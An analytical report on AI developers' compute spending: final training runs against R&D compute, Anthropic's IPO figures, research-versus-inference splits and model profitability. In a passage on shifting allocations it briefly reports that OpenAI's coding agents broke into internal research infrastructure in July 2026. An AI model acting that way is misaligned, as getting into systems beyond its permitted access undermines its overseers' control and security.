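DeepSeek left the cost of research out of its figure for training V3 and has never disclosed it. Outsiders know enough about three other developers to make a rough estimate. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of models it released. Final runs also accounted for a minority of R&D compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

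### OpenAI's compute bill for 2024

The total comes from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. The Information and The New York Times reported $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. Fourth-quarter spending was still a projection. OpenAI had amortized the research item over "multiple years", so it charged only part of the money to 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the item to $2 billion, which brings R&D compute to $5 billion and the total to $6.8 billion. These sums are what OpenAI paid to rent computing, not the price of the data centers, which belonged to Microsoft.

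Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training from research. A small model trained to test an idea could count as either, so Epoch AI combined the two.

It then estimated the cost of the final runs from outside evidence. It included the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. This period is one quarter later than the spending period because a developer pays for a run some months before the model comes out. GPT-4.5, for instance, probably trained from May to September 2024 and came out the following February.

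GPT-4.5 dominates the result. The estimate combines the chip counts and training times given earlier (40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days) with a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The ends of each range are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the true value should fall outside it one time in five. Multiplying the geometric means of the three ranges gives:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

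AIgazine's *OpenAI Spent $7B on Compute in 2024* puts the cost of the run at $400 million. The run would have cost $130 million if all three inputs were at their low ends and $1.2 billion if all were at their high ends, but they are unlikely to all be off in the same direction. If they vary independently, an 80 percent interval for the cost is about $200 million to $750 million.

For the other models, Epoch AI estimated FLOP instead of the number of chips and days. The costs in the table assume $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilization on H100s, and use the geometric mean of each range.

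| Released models | Range of training compute | Cost at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $31 million |
| Sora Turbo, a video generator | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP | $14 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP | $4 million |
| Other models, mainly updates of GPT-4o | 1–100% of GPT-4o's compute | $3 million |
| Reasoning models (o1, o3 and their variants) | 1–30% of the compute of the models they build on | $2 million |

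Together with GPT-4.5 these come to about $445 million. The published share, 9.6 percent of $5 billion, implies $480 million. That figure is slightly higher because costs can exceed the midpoint by more than they can fall below it. Sora Turbo alone would add $139 million at the top of its range.

### What the audited accounts add

The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) says that the independent journalist Ed Zitron shared audited figures for OpenAI with the Financial Times, which reported them in June 2026. According to TechSpot, the figures show research and development expenses of $7.81 billion for 2024. That total includes staff and other costs as well as computing, so it is consistent with $5 billion of R&D compute and is a rough upper limit on R&D compute spending.

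The table shows how the share of final runs changes with the total one compares them with, always using $480 million for the runs.

| What the total includes | Total | Share of final runs |
|---|---|---|
| The "training" item alone | $3.0 billion | 16% |
| Training, plus the research item as OpenAI recorded it | $4.0 billion | 12% |
| Training, plus research amortized over two years (Epoch AI) | $5.0 billion | 10% |
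| Training, plus research amortized over three years | $6.0 billion | 8% |
| All R&D expenses in the audited accounts, staff included | $7.8 billion | 6% |

The ambiguity between training and research therefore matters less than the uncertainty about GPT-4.5, which alone could put the share anywhere from roughly 5 to 17 percent. Neither is nearly large enough to change the main finding. If final runs had taken half of the $5 billion, OpenAI would have spent $2.5 billion on them, twice the cost of GPT-4.5 with every input at its high end.

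Press figures for inference vary more. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position* reports that OpenAI projected $2 billion, close to the $1.8 billion above. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* cites an estimate of $4 billion from a person familiar with the cluster that served OpenAI's users. OpenAI's 2024 cost of revenue, which should include the cost of serving paying customers, was $2.65 billion, according to TechSpot. That favors the lower estimates, unless OpenAI recorded the cost of serving free users elsewhere. The figures for OpenAI's own spending probably all exclude the computing that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products.

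### MiniMax and Z.ai

An estimate for one company in one year could be a fluke. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a follow-up for Epoch AI, repeats the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, the only other developers with usable figures. Both companies state their R&D compute spending in their listing documents. They have also published most of their models, so the cost of the final runs can be estimated from the models' FLOP.

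MiniMax's accounts are unusually clear about what the money bought. The company rents all its R&D computing. It records the part of the bill for serving users as a cost of sales and the rest as a research expense called "cloud services expenses related to training". That expense includes "architectural experimentation, large-scale evaluation, and early-stage prototyping" as well as the training of its models. If OpenAI defined "training" as broadly, much of its $3 billion for training also went to experiments.

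| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute, as Epoch AI reports it | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share of final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Total divided by final runs | 10.4 | 4.4 | 8.1 |

The dollar totals for MiniMax and Z.ai need correcting. MiniMax reports training costs of $140.6 million for calendar year 2024, but its accounts give a total of $180 million for the twelve months to September 2025, the period Denain and Wu say they used. The published share of 22.6 percent was probably calculated from the larger total. Leaving out Hailuo, MiniMax's family of video models, lowers the share by 10.4 percentage points, which is $19 million of $180 million or $15 million of $141 million. The central estimate for the main Hailuo model is $18 million, which fits the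 larger total better. If the calculation used $180 million, the 22.6 percent is correct and the final runs cost about $41 million. If it used $141 million, the correct share is 18 percent.

Z.ai's total also looks too low. GF Securities' *深耕 AI 大模型领域，各场景落地拓展业务边界* (2026), a Chinese broker's report, puts the company's computing fees at 1.15 billion yuan (about $160 million) for the first half of 2025 alone, or 72 percent of its R&D expenses. That would leave only $56 million of the total for the previous half-year, when Z.ai's R&D expenses were 1.34 billion yuan. If computing made up 72 percent of those expenses too, the twelve-month total would be nearly $300 million, and the share of final runs would be about 9 percent. The computing fees also exclude some hardware that Z.ai owns and leases, and counting it would lower the share further.

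The cost of the final runs is uncertain too. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining on H800s and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and draw 50,000 random combinations from ranges like these. Within each draw they apply the same utilization and price to every model, because both depend mostly on the hardware and the market at the time. Errors in these inputs therefore don't cancel out across models. DeepSeek reached about 35 percent utilization on the same chips when it trained V3. If MiniMax and Z.ai matched that, their final runs cost a third less than the central estimates, and the shares fall to about 15 and 8 percent. Reinforcement learning could instead raise the costs and the shares. The article puts its utilization at 5 to 20 percent in one place and 1 to 10 percent in another, and the lower range makes the same work about three times as expensive.

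Much of the uncertainty at MiniMax comes from Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, with 90 percent confidence. Without the Hailuo video models, final runs account for 12.2 percent of MiniMax's research compute, similar to the shares at OpenAI and Z.ai. This is a lower bound because it leaves out the video models' final runs but still counts their experiments in the total.

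Nearly all the plausible corrections lower the shares, so it seems safe to conclude that final runs accounted for less than half of research compute spending at all three companies. How the companies rank is uncertain. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy what works, but found the evidence inconclusive, since MiniMax fits this idea and Z.ai does not.

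### Where the rest of the money goes

OpenAI spent the remaining $4.5 billion on small-scale tests, synthetic data, basic research, and models that failed or had not been released by March 2025. No source breaks down this sum by use, but the costs of individual items show how it can get so large.

Each small-scale test used to predict how a large run will go takes little compute, but some effects appear only at scale, so the most promising ideas need larger tests. DeepSeek's comparison of 8-bit and 16-bit training took roughly 8 percent as much compute as V3's final run. Twelve or thirteen comparisons of that size would use as much compute as the final run, and a laboratory with hundreds of researchers has many more questions than that to test.

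Synthetic data can cost as much as pretraining. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, while training on one takes about 6. If a developer used a model of V3's size to generate as many tokens as V3 was trained on, generation would take a third of the FLOP of pretraining. But it would cost 17 percent more if generation ran at 10 percent utilization and training at 35 percent. Developers usually generate far less text than that, though they also discard much of what they generate.

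Failed and unreleased runs are the hardest part to see from outside. The split between released models and everything else also depends on timing. Work in late 2024 on a model released in summer 2025 counts as "other R&D" here, even if it included a full-size training run. If a company's spending rises every year, this makes the share of final runs look smaller than it would over a model's whole life, because some of each year's research is for larger future models.

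Some of the money pays for chips that sit idle between experiments or while researchers work out why a job crashed. A final run keeps the hardware busy for months, so engineers prepare it carefully. Denain and Wu therefore caution that their shares are of spending, not FLOP.

### A larger allowance for experiments

Cottier and colleagues assumed in 2024 that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a central value of 2.2. The ratios are 10.4 for OpenAI, 4.4 for MiniMax and 8.1 for Z.ai, all above that range.

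The 2024 range compares FLOP, while the company ratios compare dollars. If experiments reach only half the utilization of a final run, each dollar spent on them buys half as many FLOP, and the ratios fall to 5.7 for OpenAI, 2.7 for MiniMax and 4.6 for Z.ai. MiniMax would be inside the 2024 range and Z.ai slightly above it. But Cottier and colleagues used their multiplier to calculate costs, which assumes that a FLOP costs the same in an experiment as in the final run. The dollar ratios are therefore a better guide for estimating costs.

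The older evidence is also narrower in scope. It came from single projects, such as OPT-175B and BLOOM, whose teams counted the experiments for one model. The company ratios cover all of a year's research, including work that no released model has used yet, so they probably overstate the research a particular model needed. The project figures understate it because they leave out earlier research.

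The table applies each multiplier to two final runs and to the staff share of GPT-4's development cost. The last column starts from the low estimate of $140 million for GPT-4, including $41 million for staff, and changes only the amount of compute.

| Multiplier | Compute for GPT-4.5 (final run $400 million) | Compute for DeepSeek-V3 (final run $5.6 million) | Staff share for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
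| 2.2 (central value, 2024) | $0.9 billion | $12 million | 29% |
| 4 (top of the range, 2024) | $1.6 billion | $22 million | 19% |
| 4.4 (MiniMax) | $1.8 billion | $25 million | 17% |
| 8.1 (Z.ai) | $3.2 billion | $45 million | 10% |
| 10.4 (OpenAI) | $4.2 billion | $58 million | 8% |

A cost of $4.2 billion for GPT-4.5 would be more than four fifths of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, which seems too much for one model. An estimate of $1 billion to $2 billion would be easier to defend, though nobody has the data to confirm it. Even with the highest multiplier, the estimate for DeepSeek's V3 is far below what American companies spent on research, so DeepSeek's reputation for low costs still holds.

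The staff shares in the last column are too low, because the additional experiments also need staff to design and run them. Staff shares in real accounts are higher. Staff made up 24 percent of MiniMax's R&D expenses in 2024, counting stock, and 19 percent in the first nine months of 2025. At OpenAI, subtracting $5 billion of compute from the audited R&D expenses leaves $2.8 billion, or 36 percent, for staff, stock, data and everything else. TheWrap reports that OpenAI projected only $700 million for salaries in 2024, which would be 12 percent of salaries and the same $5 billion of compute combined. Stock may account for much of the gap between the two OpenAI figures.

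MiniMax's accounts are also evidence against the idea that staff costs keep pace with computing costs. In 2022 the company spent $5.5 million on researchers and $4.1 million on training. By 2024 its spending on training was 34 times as large, while its spending on researchers was only 7 times as large. MiniMax was growing from almost nothing, so the change was steeper than an established developer would see.

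These ratios describe 2024 and 2025, and no comparable estimate exists for 2026. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Caixin Global's *MiniMax's Revenue Jumps 280% as Business Customers Drive Growth* (2026) reports that MiniMax's R&D expenses were still rising in the first half of 2026.

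### One research budget, several models

Multiplying the cost of each model's final run by a fixed number wrongly assumes that research compute is proportional to that cost. The final runs of OpenAI's reasoning models cost about $2 million at the midpoints used above, so a multiplier of 10 would put the compute behind them at $20 million. The techniques behind these models changed how the whole industry trains models, and OpenAI very likely spent more than $20 million finding them. Any fixed multiplier also implies that GPT-5 cost less to develop than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks the opposite is more likely.

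MiniMax is a clearer case because one training bill covers quite different products. The company develops language, video, speech and music models, as its listing document explains, and a better way of scheduling work on a cluster can help all of them. There are at least three ways to work out what Hailuo 02 cost in computing, using the central estimate for its final run and a total bill of $180 million:

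- The final run alone cost $18 million.
- Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, so a division by revenue assigns it $59 million.
- Hailuo 02 made up about 40 percent of the spending on final runs, so a division by final runs assigns it $72 million.

None of these is wrong. Economists call such expenses joint costs, and any rule for dividing them is partly arbitrary. But a model's cost has a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is what the company would have saved by not making the model, which covers its final run and the experiments that served nothing else. The upper limit is what the company would have spent to make only that model, including all the shared research it relied on. For GPT-4.5, the lower limit is somewhat above $400 million. The upper limit could be several billion dollars, and it would also have to include research from before 2024 that OpenAI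 did not need to repeat.

OpenAI amortized its research compute over several years, as it would a building, thereby treating it as still useful after 2024. The $5 billion estimate reverses the amortization to count what OpenAI spent that year. Both methods are reasonable, but they assign different amounts of the same research spending to the models of 2024 and 2025.

Which figure to use depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to train a finished design should look at the cost of the final run, because it has already spent the research money. An investor who wants to know whether AI models pay for themselves should count the research too. Comparing a company's total R&D spending over several years with the revenue from all its models is better for this than trying to find the full cost of any one model.

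## Anthropic's accounts: compute for research and compute for serving users

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The 2026 figures come from the IPO prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026, and an amendment filed a week later. They combine computing for research with computing for customers. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic owns very little of the hardware it uses, so most of the money is rent. Press reports suggest that research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, but the share for 2026 is much less certain.

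### The expense by period

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the half-year totals in the table. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, gives the figures for the third quarter of 2026 and the first nine months of 2025. Figures for the remaining quarters are calculated from these totals and from Sacra's ratio of revenue to compute expense.

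| Period | Compute and infrastructure expense | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | $0.1 billion |
| First half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.05 billion (calculated) | $2.0 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.4 billion (calculated) | $3.4 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion (calculated) | $5.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.86 billion | $9.9 billion |

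Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. The first and last rows of the table give a similar rate for Anthropic. Spending in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to $39.5 billion a year, 91 times the 2023 figure. The midpoints of the two periods are 3.1 years apart, which implies growth of 4.2 times a year. Ending the calculation one quarter earlier gives 3.9 times, so the rate does not depend on the large jump in the third quarter.

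Growth in individual years was less even. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), The Information reported cloud bills for Anthropic of $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If these bills cover the same costs as the accounts, spending grew almost sixfold in 2024 and less than threefold in 2025. The 2025 bill is consistent with the accounts, since it leaves $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, which is between the amounts spent in the third quarter and in the first quarter of 2026.

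OpenAI's reported cloud bill grew by a factor of 2.4, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic is still the smaller buyer, with a 2026 total of about $29 billion if its fourth quarter only matches its third.

That would be nearly twice what the two companies' plans implied in the spring. *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that they expected to spend nearly $65 billion between them in 2026. OpenAI's share was $50 billion, which left $15 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic spent more than that in nine months.

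### Dollars and chips

Anthropic's spending on compute probably grew faster than its computing capacity in the third quarter, because the $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments was unusually expensive. The other $4.9 billion was less than the company's total compute expense in the previous quarter.

In the spring Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent its Colossus 1 data center, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. If the whole sum paid for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-hour, more than twice the going rate for one-year contracts in March 2026. The true price is lower because the deal also covers chips in Colossus 2, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is still paying a large premium.

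OpenAI has disclosed the total electrical power of the data centers it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, by assuming that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. This gives about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A second estimate, which divides OpenAI's cloud spending by rental prices, gives 1.6 million. Power roughly tripled each year, but computing capacity grew about fourfold because newer chips do more work per watt.

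The evidence for Anthropic is weaker and partly comes from a competitor. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's cloud bill that year was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons: Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year and paid for only a few months of it; it relies heavily on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's; and the two figures may not cover the same things. Epoch AI's central estimates show Anthropic's compute growing almost sixfold during 2025, from 209,000 to 1.19 million H100-equivalents, but the error ranges include anything from threefold to twelvefold growth.

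Differences in accounting also make the two companies' computing bills hard to compare. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services. Anthropic counts all the revenue from these sales, pays for the computing, and gives the cloud company a share. When Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI recorded only its 20 percent share of the revenue, at least until 2026, and did not pay for the computing. Epoch AI thinks the choice of accounting method could change its compute estimates by 10 to 25 percent.

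Outsiders cannot correct for this precisely. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) call the prospectus the first largely audited look at a leading AI company's finances, but object that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each cloud provider or earns through each. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud providers' marketplaces. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated only 20 to 25 percent of inference revenue, so the distortion has probably grown.

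### Research and serving in 2025

Epoch AI divides Anthropic's 2025 spending using figures from The Information. The company reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI takes to mean all R&D compute. Its gross margin was 40 percent, so inference for customers cost 60 percent of its $4.5 billion in revenue, or about $2.7 billion. The two parts add up to $6.8 billion, the same as the reported cloud bill. This match supports the estimate, although all the figures come from the same publication.

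Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025, half of its total compute spending. Epoch's earlier estimate was $9 billion, or 55 percent. Either way, the share fell sharply from 2024, when R&D accounted for $5 billion of $6.8 billion, or 74 percent. It fell because the cost of serving users rose more than fourfold, while spending on R&D compute rose by at least 60 percent.

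OpenAI's audited accounts broadly support the total. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. That is about $17 billion, close to the $16.3 billion cloud bill. The comparison is approximate because OpenAI also rented compute from other companies and may have paid Microsoft for things other than compute.

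### What the 2026 total allows

Sacra points out that Anthropic's compute expense for 2026 includes more than the cost of serving customers, so subtracting it from revenue does not give the gross margin. Without the gross margin, we also cannot work out from the total how much Anthropic spent on research, let alone on the final training run of any one model.

Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. At the 2025 gross margin of 40 percent, serving customers would have cost $10.2 billion, more than the quarter's entire compute expense. If serving costs consist almost entirely of compute, the margin must have risen to at least 42 percent, even if research used no compute. Under the same assumption, the table shows how the third-quarter expense would divide between research and serving at higher margins.

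| Assumed gross margin | Compute for customers | Compute for research and other uses | Share for research and other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $8.5 billion | $1.4 billion | 14% |
| 60% | $6.8 billion | $3.1 billion | 31% |
| 70% | $5.1 billion | $4.8 billion | 48% |
| 80% | $3.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 66% |

If the cost of serving customers includes expenses other than compute, such as the cloud companies' share of revenue, then Anthropic spent more on research compute than the table shows. At a margin of 70 percent, it would have spent more on research compute in three months than in all of 2025. Even at 50 percent, it would be spending $5.5 billion a year, a third more than in 2025. Research compute therefore very probably grew in dollars, but its share of the total could have risen or fallen.

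EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimates of how it used its R&D compute in the week of July 13 to 20. Safety work took about 6 percent, and research driven by AI itself took about 12 percent. If that week was typical, safety work received between $80 million and $390 million of compute in the third quarter, depending on the margin.

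Anthropic has a policy reason for measuring this. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that the company regards compute as one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify, and therefore as a possible tool if developers agree to slow down. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data to check such figures.

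There is no public breakdown of OpenAI's planned $50 billion for 2026 between research and serving users. A longer projection also combines the two. Muppidi reports in *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show* that OpenAI expected to spend about $235 billion through 2028 on training and running its models.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta own their chips and use them for much besides frontier AI, so an estimator first has to work out how much their AI laboratories receive. Alphabet's chief financial officer said that about half of Google's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that models from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used 35 percent of the cloud half, because businesses buy access to Gemini there, and that DeepMind accounted for 57 percent of the other half:

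0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

That comes to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.0 to 2.6 million. Epoch AI says the two percentages involve a lot of guesswork.

The best clue to DeepMind's research spending is an item in Alphabet's accounts called "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.8 billion in 2025. It consists mainly of shared AI research, but it includes staff, legal costs and philanthropy. Epoch AI infers from this figure, with little confidence, that DeepMind used about a million H100-equivalents for research, or about 60 percent of its compute. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took 40 percent of all Google's compute, which would be almost 90 percent of DeepMind's share. Both estimates suggest that research used more compute than serving users did, but they differ too much to establish how much more.

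Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's chips cost Google less than $1 per H100-equivalent hour, under half of what a cloud customer would pay for Nvidia chips. Comparing Google's compute bill with OpenAI's would therefore be misleading, even if Google published its bill.

Meta's research compute is even harder to estimate. In early 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, which includes the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users. Epoch AI assumes that about half of Meta's AI compute went to its AI laboratory in 2025, but considers anything from a third to four fifths plausible. Splitting the laboratory's share between research and serving users would add another guess.

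### Why the division shifts

A developer can move many of its chips between research and customers, sometimes within days. OpenAI did something similar in the summer of 2026. After its coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision) broke into internal research infrastructure in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and cut one class of GPU allocation by 59 percent, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026).

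Customer demand also varies with the time of day. Kim describes heavy users of AI products rearranging their workdays to avoid limits at peak hours. A developer with enough chips for the peak has spare ones at night, which it can use for experiments. When chips are scarce, a developer that uses them for research gives up revenue now for the chance of more later. It can raise revenue without a larger cluster by moving chips from research to serving customers, but if it keeps doing so, it will fall behind in research.

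Some compute is less flexible. When a cloud company runs a developer's models for its own customers, the developer may have no right to use those chips for anything else, even if it pays for them.

Accounting categories add a further complication because they usually follow the purpose of the work rather than the type of computation. In the reinforcement learning example priced earlier, 28 million of the 97 million chip-hours went to generating attempts, which works much like answering a customer. A company that sorted chip-hours by operation would report 29 percent of that run as inference, while one that sorted them by purpose would report none. The same question arises with synthetic data. An increase in "inference" could therefore mean more customers, or only more training that involves generating text.

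### Coding agents on the research budget

Staff use of coding agents is also inference, and at OpenAI it has grown very quickly. In early 2026 the median OpenAI researcher rarely used agents. By September the heaviest users consumed more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day, and by November $23,000 (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) measures use across OpenAI's researchers at the prices outside customers pay. The heaviest users' consumption grew more slowly than the monthly doubling in the title, perhaps because other researchers were catching up.

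At $23,000 a day, a researcher would use $5.8 million worth of tokens in 250 working days, more than four times what an average Anthropic employee cost in 2026. OpenAI's own expense is lower because customer prices include a margin. If the margin is 70 percent, the computing would cost OpenAI $1.7 million.

Typical use must be far below this, and its share of the budget was probably still small in 2026. If 1,000 researchers each used $1,000 worth of tokens a day, the total would be $250 million a year at customer prices, or half a percent of OpenAI's planned $50 billion. Six more monthly doublings would raise that to $16 billion a year, so growth at this pace must soon either slow or take chips from other uses.

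Agents can also increase the demand for other research compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers now write code faster and run more experiments, and each experiment needs chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the relation with a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, in which labor includes the work of agents:

Software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

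If agents quadruple the effective amount of labor and compute stays the same, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. An additional chip also becomes 2.1 times as valuable, because researchers have more ideas waiting to be tested. Its value returns to the old level only when compute has quadrupled too, and by then progress is four times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand R&D compute in proportion to the help its researchers got from AI. The model's exponents are assumed, but the incentive exists in any model where researchers need compute to test their ideas.

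### The case for equal spending

According to one theoretical argument, a developer will spend similar amounts on training and inference. More compute for either can improve a model's answers. The developer can also train a small model on more text, which raises the cost of training but makes every later answer cheaper.

Let T be spending on training and I spending on inference, and suppose that performance for a given group of users stays the same as long as the following product does:

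T^a × I^b

The exponents a and b measure how strongly performance depends on each kind of spending. If they are equal, performance depends only on the product T × I. A developer that spends $9 billion on training and $1 billion on inference could then get the same performance by spending $3 billion on each, saving $4 billion.

In general, a developer that cuts training by 1 percent has to raise inference by a/b percent to make up for it. The exchange saves money until 1 percent of T costs as much as a/b percent of I, so the cheapest division is:

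T ÷ I = a ÷ b

Equal spending is a special case. If a tenfold increase in inference is worth only a threefold increase in training, a is about twice b, and the developer should spend twice as much on training. Either share of the budget becomes negligible only when the tradeoff is very lopsided.

The table compares this prediction with reported spending, using R&D compute as the measure of training.

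| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 2.8 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8 billion | $8 billion | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 3.7 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 20 |

In 2025, the two large developers each spent nearly equal amounts on R&D compute and inference, and OpenAI had moved toward that balance. But this result depends on using all R&D compute as the measure of training. The tradeoff between training and inference concerns a particular model, so the cost of final runs may be the better measure. OpenAI spent about $480 million on final runs in 2024, a quarter of what it spent on inference. Relative to an equal split, OpenAI spent almost three times too much on training if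 all R&D compute counts, but far too little if only final runs count.

Timing matters as much, because research usually benefits later models, when the company has more users. OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute was 2.8 times its inference spending that year, but 0.6 times its inference spending in 2025. A fast-growing developer may therefore seem to overspend on research in any single year, even if it divides its money well over the life of its models.

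Z.ai has few paying customers and cannot choose to spend more on serving them, so its ratio of 20 is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems. Other companies also run the models that Z.ai and MiniMax have published, and they pay for that computing themselves, so it is missing from Z.ai's and MiniMax's accounts. OpenAI's accounts have a smaller gap of this kind. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft may have run OpenAI's models for its own customers using additional compute equal to up to a quarter of OpenAI's. At OpenAI's average cost, that would add $4 billion to inference in 2025 and lower the ratio from 1.0 to about 0.7.

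Because so many ratios are defensible, OpenAI's even split in 2025 is weak evidence that the company was following this logic. Demand is a simpler explanation. Paying customers determine how much inference a developer must provide, while investors and revenue determine how much compute is left for research. The two amounts can be equal for a year as one overtakes the other.

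## OpenAI and Anthropic: revenue, expected returns and the decision to spend more

The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion in January 2026 to $105 billion in August, yet both companies plan to spend more on computing than their current revenue could cover. They expect revenue from future models to make up the difference. Whether they are right depends largely on how much each model brings in before a better one replaces it.

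### Each model as its own business

Dario Amodei argues that an AI company can lose more money every year even if each of its models is profitable. He made the case in an August 2025 podcast interview, Cheeky Pint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes his example, which starts with a model that costs $100 million to train in 2023 and brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company also trains a $1 billion model. The table continues the pattern and assumes that the company stops training after 2025.

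| Year | Training of the next model | Revenue from the previous model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $100 million | – | –$100 million |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $200 million | –$800 million |
| 2025 | $10 billion | $2 billion | –$8 billion |
| 2026 | None | $20 billion | +$20 billion |

The three models together cost $11.1 billion and bring in twice that, but the profit appears only in the last year. If each model costs g times as much as the one before, and brings in r times its own cost a year later, then:

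Company's result for the year = (r – g) × cost of the previous model

In Amodei's example r is 2 and g is 10, so the company loses eight times the cost of its previous model. It would make a profit if g fell below 2. The cost of actual final training runs grew much more slowly than tenfold, at about 2.4 times a year up to 2023. At that rate the yearly loss would be 40 percent of the previous model's cost.

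The twofold return is an assumption, and it does not account for the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's gross margin was reportedly 40 percent in 2025. At that margin, revenue of $200 million leaves $80 million, less than the $100 million the model cost to train. A twofold return covers the training cost only if the margin is at least 50 percent.

Dubach's objection concerns the last row of the table. If a company stops training, open-source models will catch up and offer the same capabilities for much less, so it may never collect the $20 billion. A model pays for itself only if:

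monthly revenue × gross margin × months before it is superseded > cost of developing it

A company has some control over its prices and its costs, but its competitors largely decide how many months it gets.

### GPT-5's four months

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, applied this test to GPT-5 for Epoch AI. OpenAI released the model on August 7, 2025, and replaced it with GPT-5.2 on December 11. No one outside the company knows how much revenue a single model brings in, so the researchers counted all of OpenAI's sales during those 127 days, including older models and ChatGPT subscriptions. They relied on statements by OpenAI and on press reports. In March 2026, they raised their estimate of inference costs after receiving new information.

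OpenAI's monthly revenue passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year, which gives roughly $6 billion for GPT-5's period. The inference estimate starts from a reported margin of 33 percent on the full year's revenue of $13.1 billion, which implies an inference bill of $8.8 billion. It then assigns GPT-5's period a share of that bill in proportion to its revenue.

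| Item | Estimate for GPT-5's period |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.1 billion |
| Inference compute and related equipment | $4.3 billion |
| Staff who run and sell the models, including stock | $1.2 billion |
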